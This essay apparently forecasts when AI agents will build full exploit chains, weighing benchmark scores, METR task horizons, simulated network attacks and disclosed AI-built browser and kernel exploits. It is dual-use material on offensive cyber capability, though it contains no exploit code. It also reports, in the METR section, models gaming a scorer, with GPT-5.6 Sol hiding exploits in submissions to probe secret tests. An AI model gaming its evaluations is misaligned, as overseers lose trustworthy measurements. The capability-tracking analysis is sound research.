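The stages of a link have to fit each other closely. An early stage determines how much control over memory the attacker has and in what form, and the agent designs the next stage around that. If a later stage turns out to need something different, the agent has to change the early stage, which may break everything it has built since. Saved code preserves the agent's choices but not always the reasons for them, so an agent starting again from the code can easily undo a choice that mattered.

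Failures can also be hard to learn from, particularly in the kernel. Wang and colleagues explain that everything running on a machine shares the kernel's memory, so an attacker struggles to predict its layout. Many kernel flaws depend on timing that the attacker only partly controls, and a crash leaves little information about its cause. A failed attempt might mean that the idea is wrong, the code has a mistake, or the attempt was unlucky. ExploitGym does not have a known working exploit for every task, so the flaw might also be impossible to exploit.

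A sound approach that works only one time in ten will fail five times in a row 59% of the time, and the chance of an unbroken run of failures doesn't drop below 5% until the 29th attempt. An agent that gives up after five failures will therefore discard good approaches, but trying everything 29 times will exhaust its budget. Wherever it sets the limit, the agent needs an accurate record of what it has tried. Without one it will repeat dead ends, and if its notes rule out a good idea after too few failures, it will never return to it.

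ExploitGym's timings show that models differ greatly in how long they keep making progress. Claude Opus 4.7 often gave up soon after judging a flaw impossible to exploit. Of the two hours allowed, it spent an average of 14 minutes on each task and 22 minutes on the ones it solved. Every other model spent longer on the average task than on its successes. Opus 4.6 kept working for longer but gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes, even when Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours. Claude Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours, with no clear plateau.

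### What happens when an agent keeps going

When an agent gives up early, its score doesn't show how far it could have got. Kang and colleagues tested this on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, with up to 2,000 turns per run instead of the usual 300. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Under the benchmark's original rule, a run ends when the model replies without taking an action, for example to say it can go no further. DeepSeek ended 97% of its runs this way and MiMo 93%. The researchers then reran the same tasks and asked the model to carry on whenever it stopped. When a run's history grew too long, the model summarised it and restarted from the summary, with its files still in place.

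Continuing past the first stop raised the average number of verified capabilities per run from 3.07 to 4.90 out of 16 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo. These averages compare separate sets of runs, but about half of the runs that continued also gained at least one more capability after their first stop.

The gains faded quickly. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200 but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600, when it tried to stop on 42% of its turns. On the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, continuation raised the cost of a DeepSeek run from $0.21 under the original rule to $3.36. This 16-fold increase in cost yielded 1.7 times as many capabilities.

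Even so, one long run beat three short ones. On those 21 flaws, a single continued MiMo run earned 40% of the available capabilities on average, while three ordinary runs pooled together earned 32%. For DeepSeek the figures were 37% and 25%. (The comparison is unfair on cost, because the price of one continued DeepSeek run would have paid for 16 ordinary ones.)

The summaries caused some of the trouble. In 83% of DeepSeek's runs and 49% of MiMo's, the model wrote in at least one summary that a capability was impossible. Some of these judgments were false, since DeepSeek later achieved the capability in 43 cases and MiMo in 18, or 11% and 14% of the cases that Kang and colleagues compared. The real share of false judgments is probably higher, because a model that has labeled a goal impossible will seldom work on it long enough to achieve it.

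After restarting from a summary with such a verdict, DeepSeek worked for 66 turns on average before it next tried to stop, compared with 116 turns after other summaries. Runs with a summary that judged a capability unachievable went on to achieve it about half as often as other runs at the same flaw. Part of that gap comes from how the runs were compared, since the total for the other runs includes capabilities achieved before any summary was written. A run that is already stuck is also more likely to produce a pessimistic summary, so the study can't show whether these summaries cause failure or only reflect it.

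Kang and colleagues then tried a better way of managing what the agent remembers. They measured coverage, which counts every capability a model achieved in any of three runs. On the 21 flaws, MiMo's coverage rose from 32.4% under the original stopping rule to 67.0% with the better method. Continuing past the original stopping point with ordinary summaries accounted for more than half of that rise, bringing coverage to 53.3%. For DeepSeek, continuing raised coverage from 25.3% to 49.1%, and better memory management added less than three points. Neither model had fully exploited any of these flaws under the original rule, but with the better method MiMo exploited five and DeepSeek two.

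### What survives a restart

One of the study's comparisons helps separate the value of files from the value of memory. DeepSeek periodically lost its whole history, with no summary, and kept only exploit code that had already earned verified capabilities. It averaged 5.17 capabilities on the 21 flaws, against 3.51 under the original rule and 5.95 with summaries. Working code alone preserved about two-thirds of the benefit of continuing with summaries, which is good evidence that checkpoints help.

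Summaries may matter more in the later stages. DeepSeek reached memory outside V8's inner sandbox in 10 of 63 runs with summaries and 4 of 63 without them. Numbers this small could differ by chance, but the difference is in the expected direction if coherence matters, because later stages depend on more earlier choices.

More frequent restarts had mixed effects. A tighter limit on how much history DeepSeek could hold made it restart about 17 times per run instead of three or four, but its average fell only from 5.95 to 5.68. Under the better memory method, the same limit lowered the average from 6.65 to 5.49. Kang and colleagues suspect that summaries lose information and that complex exploits may need long stretches of work on one continuous history.

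I think this is fairly strong support for checkpoints in the early stages of a link, but weak evidence about the later ones. Both models are also well behind the frontier. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on the same 41 flaws. Even if memory of old flaws helped, that score suggests early stopping is no longer much of an obstacle there for the best models.

### Long attacks on simulated networks

AISI tested sustained work in a different way, by having stronger models attack cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, from start to finish. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, a company network that requires 32 steps to take over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack, and it allowed models up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

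In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next month, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Small error rates add up over 32 steps. If every step had the same chance of success and the agent had one try at each, it would need 96.3% reliability per step to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. Real agents can recover from mistakes, and much of sustaining a long attack is recovering from them.

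Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. If failure were equally likely at every step, those attempts would have averaged about 12. Perhaps the later steps are harder, or perhaps errors build up, but seven attempts are too few to tell.

METR's horizons predict Mythos Preview's results on this range better than Opus 4.6's. The curve for Opus 4.6 implies about a 42% chance of completing a 20-hour task, but it completed none of its ten attempts and averaged 16 steps. A 16-hour horizon for Mythos Preview implies a little under 50% for the same task, which is close to its results. Opus 4.6 may have been worse at long sequences than its horizon implied, and Mythos Preview may have lost that weakness. But repeated attempts at one task tend to end the same way, so ten failures on one range are weaker evidence than ten failures on different tasks would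 be.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared seven models on the ranges and found that progress grew with the logarithm of the token budget, with no plateau. Each tenfold increase in tokens brought roughly the same number of extra steps. DeepSeek's progress on ExploitBench slowed much more sharply. Its gain between turns 501 and 600 was about a fortieth of its gain between turns 101 and 200, whereas it would have been about a quarter if progress had grown with the logarithm of the number of turns. This may be because a network offers more things to try than a single flaw does, but the models were also different.

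Irregular, a company that tests AI models on offensive security, worked with OpenAI to compare models' performance on short and long tasks in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on short network attacks and 85% on short vulnerability tasks, but 27% on long scenarios that required planning, adapting and recovering from failures. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both kinds of short task and 59% on the long scenarios, completing nine of the ten at least once. Because the short tasks left little room for improvement, we can't tell from these scores which ability grew faster. But Sol's main weakness was in long work, and Astra removed a good part of that weakness.

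### A harder network and newer models

Zero Energy, AISI's newest range, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that successful attacks took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An agent that works for almost two days without human help, and succeeds every time, can clearly sustain a long attack. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This is much closer to exploit development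 than following a planted route.

Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never succeeded on Zero Energy, and the later Astra models always did. METR's shallow curve doesn't rule out such a jump, because it averages over many tasks, some of which suit an agent much better than others. Forecasters should allow for a similar jump in exploit chains, where success against a particular browser could go from zero to routine within a few months.

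However, AISI made a setup mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models effectively started with a foothold inside the network, though without login credentials. The network had automated security controls but no security team responding to the attack, and it was smaller than most corporate networks. AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

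Zero Energy is hard to place on the horizon scale. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, but that doesn't show how long a human attacker would need, because building a network is a different job from breaking into it. Some coverage nonetheless compared the five months with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took a little over five hours.

### How a network attack differs from an exploit chain

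The Last Ones is an easier target than a browser. The agent starts with access to the network, which has no defenders and contains a route that AISI planted. The steps are also short, averaging less than 40 minutes of expert work (20 hours over 32 steps), whereas the hardest stretch in the Pixel 9 chain might take 160 hours. Completing the range shows that an agent can keep track of many small results, but not that it can work for weeks on one difficult problem.

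Progress in a network attack also tends to last, because a stolen password or a foothold on another computer usually stays useful while the agent works on the next step. The links of an exploit chain, however, have to work one after another every time the chain runs, and a crash can send the attacker back to the beginning.

A joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts but could not use any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run its own code. The most capable models did so with 20 of the flaws on average. An agent can therefore occasionally complete a long network attack without being able to finish one link of an exploit chain.

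### How much the question moves the date

The disagreement about coherence is worth about six months for the Pixel 9 chain (June or December 2027) and about a year for XBOW's.

A forecast between the two would treat the early stages of a link as separable and the later ones as a single piece of work, as Kang and colleagues' results suggest. If the later stages make up three-quarters of the first Pixel 9 link, the longest single piece of work is 240 hours, and the horizon reaches that length in August 2027.

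## Testing whether horizons track exploit skill across models

Every projected date so far relies on a horizon that METR measured mostly on ordinary software work. If that horizon also predicts exploit development, models with longer horizons should exploit more flaws. Only four models have both a METR horizon and a published ExploitGym score, so the test is small, but it is the most direct one available.

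### How ExploitGym works

Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks starts from a real flaw that developers have since fixed. Of these tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 involve V8 and 193 involve the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It has one attempt and two hours to build an exploit that runs its own code with permissions it should not have. To prove success, it has to read a secret that only such code can reach.

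A second AI agent then judges whether the exploit used the assigned flaw, because agents often got in another way. GPT-5.5 obtained the secret on 210 tasks but used the assigned flaw on only 120 of them. Claude Mythos Preview obtained it on 226 and used the assigned flaw on 157. Wang and colleagues report that when agents used a different flaw, they had usually noticed a more powerful one close to the one assigned. Either flaw would serve an attacker, so the official scores understate what these agents can do.

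The main scores are for software with its standard defenses switched off, including random memory layouts, V8's inner sandbox and limits on which parts of the kernel an ordinary program can reach. Wang and colleagues switched these defenses on and reran the tasks that each model had solved. The models succeeded again in only 69 of 369 cases (19%). The rate was highest for kernel tasks, at 33%, compared with 23% for V8 and 15% for ordinary programs.

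| Model | METR 50% horizon | METR 80% horizon | ExploitGym successes | Ordinary programs / V8 / kernel | Successes left with defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | 157 | 107 / 38 / 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | None | 120 | 71 / 27 / 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 54 | 38 / 15 / 1 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 15 | 12 / 2 / 1 | 0 |
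| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.8 hours | 1 hour 30 minutes | 12 | 10 / 2 / 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | None | None | 7 | 4 / 3 / 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | None | None | 4 | 4 / 0 / 0 | 0 |

A perfect score is impossible because, the benchmark's developers told Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code when defenses are off. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are therefore about 27% of what is possible. As on ExploitBench, even a V8 success with defenses on is only one link in an exploit chain.

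### Where the ranking fits and where it fails

Mythos Preview has the longest horizon and the highest score. Among the other models, horizon length tracks exploit skill poorly. GPT-5.4 has about half the horizon of Opus 4.6 but exploited 3.6 times as many flaws. Gemini 3.1 Pro has almost the same horizon as GPT-5.4 but exploited fewer than a quarter as many.

The four models form six pairs, and in four of those pairs the model with the longer horizon also exploited more flaws. A random ordering would do at least that well 38% of the time. Three of those four pairs include Mythos Preview, and without it the model with the longer horizon exploited more flaws in only one of the three remaining pairs. The 80% horizons do worse, ranking GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the reverse of their ExploitGym order.

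The missing horizons are hard to estimate. GPT-5.5 scored close to an early version of Mythos Preview on security benchmarks, and METR measured that version, so about 16 hours is a natural guess for GPT-5.5's horizon. That guess would improve the fit, but it uses security skill to estimate the horizon that is supposed to predict security skill. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6, and if its horizon is at least as long, its score of seven is another case where ranking models by horizon fails.

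GPT-5.4's horizon may fit its exploit score poorly partly because of how METR treats cheating. Smith reported on the site gentic.news that the model's horizon is 5.7 hours if attempts to game the scorer count as failures and about 13 hours if they count as successes. With the higher figure, the horizons of all four models would line up with their exploit scores. This is weak evidence, because the other three models have no published figures that count such attempts as successes. It is still worth taking seriously, because gaming a scorer and exploiting a program both involve finding a weakness that a designer overlooked, and a model that is good at this gets a shorter measured horizon whenever it games METR's scorer.

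METR (2026) found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs than in those of any public model it had tested with the same setup. In some runs, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. METR estimated Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded the cheating runs, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. It doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

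The Opus 4.6 figure is also uncertain. It falls to about seven hours without the suite's public tasks, which would make Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nearly equal in general ability. That still would not explain a 3.6-fold difference in exploits.

### Early stopping and refusals

A model can score badly because it gives up or declines the work. Opus 4.7 often gave up early, which is the most likely reason it scored below Opus 4.6. It averaged 54 model calls and $3.40 per task, compared with 286 calls and $21.76 for Opus 4.6.

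Effort does not explain the larger gaps, though. Mythos Preview averaged 289 calls per task, almost the same as Opus 4.6, but succeeded ten times as often. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes stopped early too, but it exploited a tenth as many flaws as GPT-5.5 despite averaging more time per task (76 minutes versus 70).

Refusals matter even less. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, which would have added about two exploits at its usual success rate, and GLM-5.1 refused 23. These counts come from tests with the companies' safety filters off. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped every attempt, usually before the model acted.

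Differences in setup are harder to rule out. Each model ran in a recommended coding tool, generally its own developer's, whereas METR chooses its own setup. Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions. Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 and used a single AI judge, Claude, for both. In a check, the judge's verdicts matched those of human experts on 56 of 58 runs, and in the other two it accepted an exploit of the wrong flaw. Errors at that rate could inflate Mythos Preview's score slightly but could not produce a tenfold gap.

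### The Firefox 147 experiment

Anthropic's own comparison of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview shows a much bigger jump. In the March experiment on Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in about 350 attempts, and Ben Asher and colleagues got no successes from five other Claude models, including Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic then turned the experiment into a benchmark for the comparison, and reports that Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits and gained partial control of the program 29 more times.

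The benchmark uses crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories. Each model gets five trials per category, or 250 in all, and must choose which flaw to pursue before building an exploit. The goal and the target are the same as in March, without a process sandbox or the browser's other extra defenses.

In the charts that *Firefox 147* transcribes, Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72.4% of trials and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%, a 90-fold difference. But according to the Mythos Preview system card, almost all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two flaws, even when the instructions had pointed the model elsewhere. When Anthropic removed those flaws, full successes dropped to 4.4%, or about 11 trials. The share of trials that reached at least partial control changed little, at 85.2%.

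Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws across the two versions, and Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. That gap is much smaller than 181 against two, but it is a better measure of how many different problems each model can solve. The 181 is better evidence of reliability, since Mythos Preview could recognise the most promising flaws and exploit them nearly every time.

Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better without the two best flaws, rising from almost no full successes to 0.8%. Anthropic guesses that the model could recognise those flaws as promising but could not exploit them, so it spent its time on problems too hard for it. A score on this benchmark therefore depends on choosing which flaws to pursue as well as on skill at exploiting them.

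### How much the horizon changed

The 50% horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to at least 16 for Mythos Preview, an increase of at least a third. This minimum is nearly useless for the comparison because METR's suite is unreliable beyond 16 hours. At the top of METR's confidence interval, 55 hours, the increase would be 4.6-fold.

The 80% horizon avoids most of this problem, since both values fall well inside the range of the suite. It rose 2.7-fold, from 70 minutes to 186, between models released two months apart. That is 1.4 doublings, which would take about six months at METR's rate since 2023. The general horizon therefore jumped too, but by much less than the exploit scores. The true change may be somewhat larger, because METR tested the early version of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version in April.

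METR's success curve lets us compare jumps in exploit success with jumps in horizon. On that curve, the odds of success (successes per failure) at a fixed task are proportional to the horizon raised to the power b, the curve's steepness. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the odds rose about 12-fold on ExploitGym and 325-fold on Firefox. If b is 2/3, a typical value for METR's tasks, the horizon would have to grow 44-fold to produce the ExploitGym gain and almost 6,000-fold to produce the Firefox gain.

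Nothing else about Mythos Preview suggests a 6,000-fold gain. More likely, METR's b is too low for these benchmarks. METR's suite mixes many kinds of task, which flattens its curve. Firefox 147 is close to a single task attempted 250 times, where a small gain in skill can take a model from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

### Seven months ahead of trend

An index that combines many benchmarks is less sensitive to the quirks of any one of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one scale. On that scale, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

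A seven-month lead is large but far short of a 90-fold leap. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend when it came out two months earlier, Mythos Preview is about nine months of progress ahead of it. At a doubling every 4.2 months, nine months would multiply a horizon by a little over four. That is more than the measured 2.7-fold rise in the 80% horizon, but Epoch AI's interval is wide enough that the two could easily be the same.

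Much of Mythos Preview's lead on the index comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and a benchmark of attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain). The evidence behind the index therefore overlaps with the scores above. Epoch AI limits its conclusion to exploit development. It found no comparable proof of a jump in finding flaws, where companies sharply increased their spending as Mythos Preview arrived.

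### Models released since June 2026

Newer models have continued to improve. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports the results for Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* gives the Opus 4.8 figure.

| Model | Firefox 147: full exploits | Firefox 147: at least partial control | Anthropic's general capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | – |
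| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | – | – |
| Opus 5 | 52.4% | 87.2% | 160.7 |
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | – |
| Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 90.0% | 159.5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.0% | – | 162.0 |

Published material may have helped these models. Ben Asher and colleagues published a detailed account of one Firefox exploit in March, and the training data of later models could include it. A benchmark score of 98% also leaves little room to measure further improvement.

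Anthropic's other tests leave more room for scores to rise. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 completed 222 full exploits in 410 runs. In a test where the model had to find a flaw by itself in fully updated open-source software, Mythos 5.1 gained complete control over the program's execution on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on four. Mythos 5.1 also beat Mythos 5 on a revised ExploitGym with 869 tasks. In that comparison each model judged its own exploits, so small differences may be unreliable.

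OpenAI's models improved quickly too. Penligent, a security company, relays an ExploitBench score of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 100%. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra also found and used two zero-days during OpenAI's follow-up test on recent flaws. Zero-days are previously unknown flaws, so Astra can't have remembered these two.

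The best comparison of the two models comes from FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real systems. Irregular reports that Sol solved 34 and Astra 86, so the odds of success rose about 3.5-fold. If Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours and Astra's about 40, the horizon rose by about the same factor. The match is partly luck, since METR does not endorse the 11.3-hour figure and the 40-hour figure comes from a revised suite. Still, exploit skill and horizon grew together across these two models, which come from one company and were tested on a broad set of targets.

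### A crossed pass mark or a separate skill

The sudden rise from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview has two plausible explanations. General ability may have grown fairly steadily, with a modest gain pushing many near misses past the threshold for success. Or exploit development may be a separate skill, at which Mythos Preview is better than its general horizon suggests.

In ExploitGym, a harder pass mark widens the gap between models. Mythos Preview succeeded on 2.9 times as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with defenses off, and 15 times as many with defenses on. Only the difficulty changed, since the models and flaws were the same. On Firefox, an easier pass mark narrows the gap. If partial control counts as a pass, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks from 90-fold to less than sixfold.

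The Opus models then improved across the same range in stages. The odds of a full Firefox exploit rose 12-fold from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 and another 11-fold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The success rate rose by eight percentage points in the first step and 44 in the second, so the second might have looked like a breakthrough to anyone who considered only success rates.

The unit of measurement can also exaggerate growth. On the smart-contract benchmark, Cheng and colleagues found that the simulated money stolen by Anthropic's models has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, six times as fast as METR's horizon has doubled since 2023. The newest version of the benchmark has only 12 contracts, and Mythos Preview stole about 75% more than the next-best model largely because it was the only one to exploit all 12.

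However, a pass mark cannot reverse the order of two models, so a reversed order points to a separate skill. GPT-5.4 beat Opus 4.6 by a wide margin despite having a shorter horizon. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws to Mythos Preview's 12, but did worse than Mythos Preview on the other two kinds of target. Opus 5 scores slightly above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index, well within the margin of error, yet Mythos 5 built 221 Firefox exploits to Opus 5's 131. The two models found flaws in open-source software equally often, in about 80% of trials, so the difference lies in turning a flaw into an exploit.

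I think the pass mark explains most of the size of the jump, and the separate skill explains most of the mismatches in the ranking. To estimate roughly how large those mismatches are, suppose Mythos Preview's 12-fold gain in odds over Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym reflects nine months of progress. Then b is about 1.7 on this benchmark, and GPT-5.4's score matches that of a model with about twice the horizon of Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's measured horizon is half that of Opus 4.6, so the error is a factor of four to five, or about nine months of progress. Using the lower estimate of seven to eight hours for Opus 4.6's horizon, the error is closer to six months.

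An error of that size matters little in a projection to 2029, but it is large in one for next year. A forecaster judging whether a particular model can build exploits should look at its exploit scores first and use its horizon only if there are none.

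## Comparing the projection with chains built using AI

Most exploit benchmarks cover only a single link of a chain, but in 2026 Anthropic and XBOW disclosed attacks on real products that used more than one. Anthropic published its first group in April and five more attacks in October, and XBOW built a Chrome chain in August. The projected dates were July 2028 for a 1,200-hour chain and 2029 for a Chrome chain like XBOW's, so the projection looks about two years too slow. However, it is for agents that work without human steering, and people took part in some of these attacks.

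### Mythos Preview, April 2026

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that, in about a month of testing by Anthropic, the model had written nearly a dozen Linux kernel exploits that each combined two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities. Such an exploit lets someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take complete control of it, even with all the kernel's defenses on. The vulnerabilities were zero-days that Mythos Preview had found itself.

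Anthropic calls these exploits chains, but each crosses only one security boundary, between an ordinary user and the kernel. One vulnerability might let the attacker read protected memory and another might let the attacker change it, but neither is much use alone. Each exploit is therefore closer to one very laborious link in a chain from a web page to the operating system than to the whole chain.

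People did little in these cases beyond setting up the search. Anthropic's staff gave short, general instructions, and its software divided the code among many copies of the model. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview independently found the kernel flaws and combined them.

Staff scanned the Linux code several thousand times. A similar search of OpenBSD, another operating system, took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000, or under $20 per run. At that price, 3,000 scans of Linux would have cost up to $60,000. The run that found the most serious OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

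Mythos Preview also failed at some targets. It found a flaw in the software that separates virtual machines from their host, and many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not turn any of them into a working exploit.

The best evidence of the model's reliability comes from a test on known vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave it 100 Linux flaws reported in 2024 and 2025, and it picked 40 as potentially exploitable. It then tried to write an exploit for each of the 40, adding other flaws where necessary, and more than half of these attempts succeeded without human help. The two exploits that Anthropic chose to document need a permission that most well-secured machines don't give to ordinary users, which makes them less useful to an attacker.

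The model could have read about those older flaws in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because its exploits for new flaws were just as sophisticated. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported a later test on flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel that became public after the model's training data ended. Mythos produced its first working demonstration against the Windows kernel in 31 minutes, but this was again one link in a chain, and the flaw was already known.

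Anthropic claims that Mythos Preview wrote some exploits in hours that expert penetration testers said would have taken them weeks. Penetration testers break into their clients' systems to find weaknesses, and many rarely write kernel exploits. Their estimate may therefore be closer than a veteran kernel researcher's to what METR measures, which is the time a skilled newcomer takes. But nobody timed the testers, "weeks" could mean two or ten, and Anthropic chose which examples to mention.

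Task horizons measure tasks by how long they take a person, so the relevant figure in this claim is the "weeks", not the "hours". An exploit that takes a person four working weeks is a 160-hour task, however long the agent takes.

### The browser exploits that staff extended

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, without help, found and combined the flaws needed for the first part of an attack on several browsers. Staff then "worked with Mythos Preview to increase" the severity of these exploits. They turned one into an attack that lets a malicious website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. They combined another with a sandbox escape and an exploit that gains higher privileges, creating a web page that lets the attacker write to the operating system's kernel when a victim visits it.

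This second attack is a full exploit chain, and Anthropic had it by 7 April 2026. What staff contributed is unclear, because "worked with" could mean anything from naming a goal to repairing the code. In the same post, Carlini and colleagues say that the model autonomously wrote an exploit that escapes a browser's sandbox. In May, Cheng and colleagues went further and said the model could combine partial exploits into end-to-end attacks. These statements may refer to other exploits, or staff may have helped only a little with the second attack.

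In April, Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of many exploits it could not yet release. When it releases one, anyone can check whether the document matches its fingerprint. A match will prove that Anthropic had the exploit by April, but not who wrote which part.

### XBOW's Chrome chain, August 2026

XBOW's chain has better outside confirmation. It used three zero-days to get from a web page through both of Chrome's nested sandboxes and start a program on a Windows computer. The user only had to load the page. Dolan-Gavitt demonstrated it on an official beta release of Chrome. 中央社's *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), a Chinese version of XBOW's press release published by Taiwan's Central News Agency, adds that Google's engineers reproduced the exploit before fixing the flaws. Google paid XBOW $250,000, the first award Google has made for a full Chrome chain under rules it introduced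 in 2026.

The work took six days, from 2 to 7 August, and cost about $40,000 in usage of GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone could buy access to. Mythos Preview's runs on ExploitBench cost about $200 each, so the same money would pay for roughly 200 of them. The six days were therefore a large search with many attempts, rather than one agent working through a long job from beginning to end.

XBOW's researchers divided the work into five campaigns that ran in parallel. One was a broad search for flaws, three concentrated on the boundaries the chain had to cross, and the last joined the parts. Dolan-Gavitt describes the division of labor in some detail:

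- The agents searched the source code, tested ideas, built demonstrations of flaws and developed the exploit for each stage.
- The researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches and decided which parts to join.

The researchers also prepared backup routes and standardised how the parts connected. As a result, when XBOW learned that Google already knew about one of the flaws, it was able to replace that part and keep the rest, according to The Hacker News.

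Only one researcher, Dolan-Gavitt, built the awarded chain with the agents. Working ten hours a day for six days would come to 60 hours, and working around the clock would come to 144. XBOW's estimate for a human team is 4,160 to 6,240 hours, about 70 to 100 times as long as 60 hours. The more cautious estimate of 1,200 hours is still 20 times as long.

The six-day figure doesn't count the work XBOW had learned from earlier in the year. The company set itself the challenge in January, and its first full chain took two months. That is about ten times as long as six days, but at a doubling time of 4.3 months, the general horizon would only have roughly tripled between January and August. This comparison is loose because horizons don't measure speed. Still, a good part of the improvement probably came from XBOW's experience and tools, and some may have come from luck in finding flaws that could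 be chained together.

### Anthropic's five attacks, October 2026

In *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, Anthropic says that it used an "unreleased, internal research model" over several months to find critical flaws in widely used software, and describes five "attack chains". The table combines Anthropic's descriptions with the conditions and dates in The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026).

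| Target | What the attack achieves | What it needs | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Runs a program outside the browser's sandbox | One visit to a web page | 20 October |
| Safari | Lets a website read data from other sites where the user is signed in | One visit to a web page | 29 June |
| Android | Copies photos and other data from a locked phone | Physical access to the phone | Yes, according to Anthropic |
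| Windows | Crashes a server and keeps it down | A server that accepts a particular kind of web request | April |
| Linux | Runs commands with full control, without logging in | A server that uses a particular networking feature | 15 October |

The five attacks differ more than some press accounts suggest. *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) calls them all exploit chains. In its own section headings, Anthropic claims remote code execution (running the attacker's program on someone else's machine) only for Chrome and Linux. The Windows heading describes a denial of service, which knocks a server offline but doesn't take it over. The Android heading describes a way past the lock screen, which Anthropic tested on a Pixel 9, according to Ticong.

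Two of Anthropic's statements about human involvement are also easy to confuse. In its introduction, Anthropic refers to "little to no user interaction", which describes what the victim has to do. The Hacker News quotes Anthropic as saying that the work needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", which describes what its own staff did. Only the second statement is relevant to autonomy, and Anthropic didn't break down what people did at each step.

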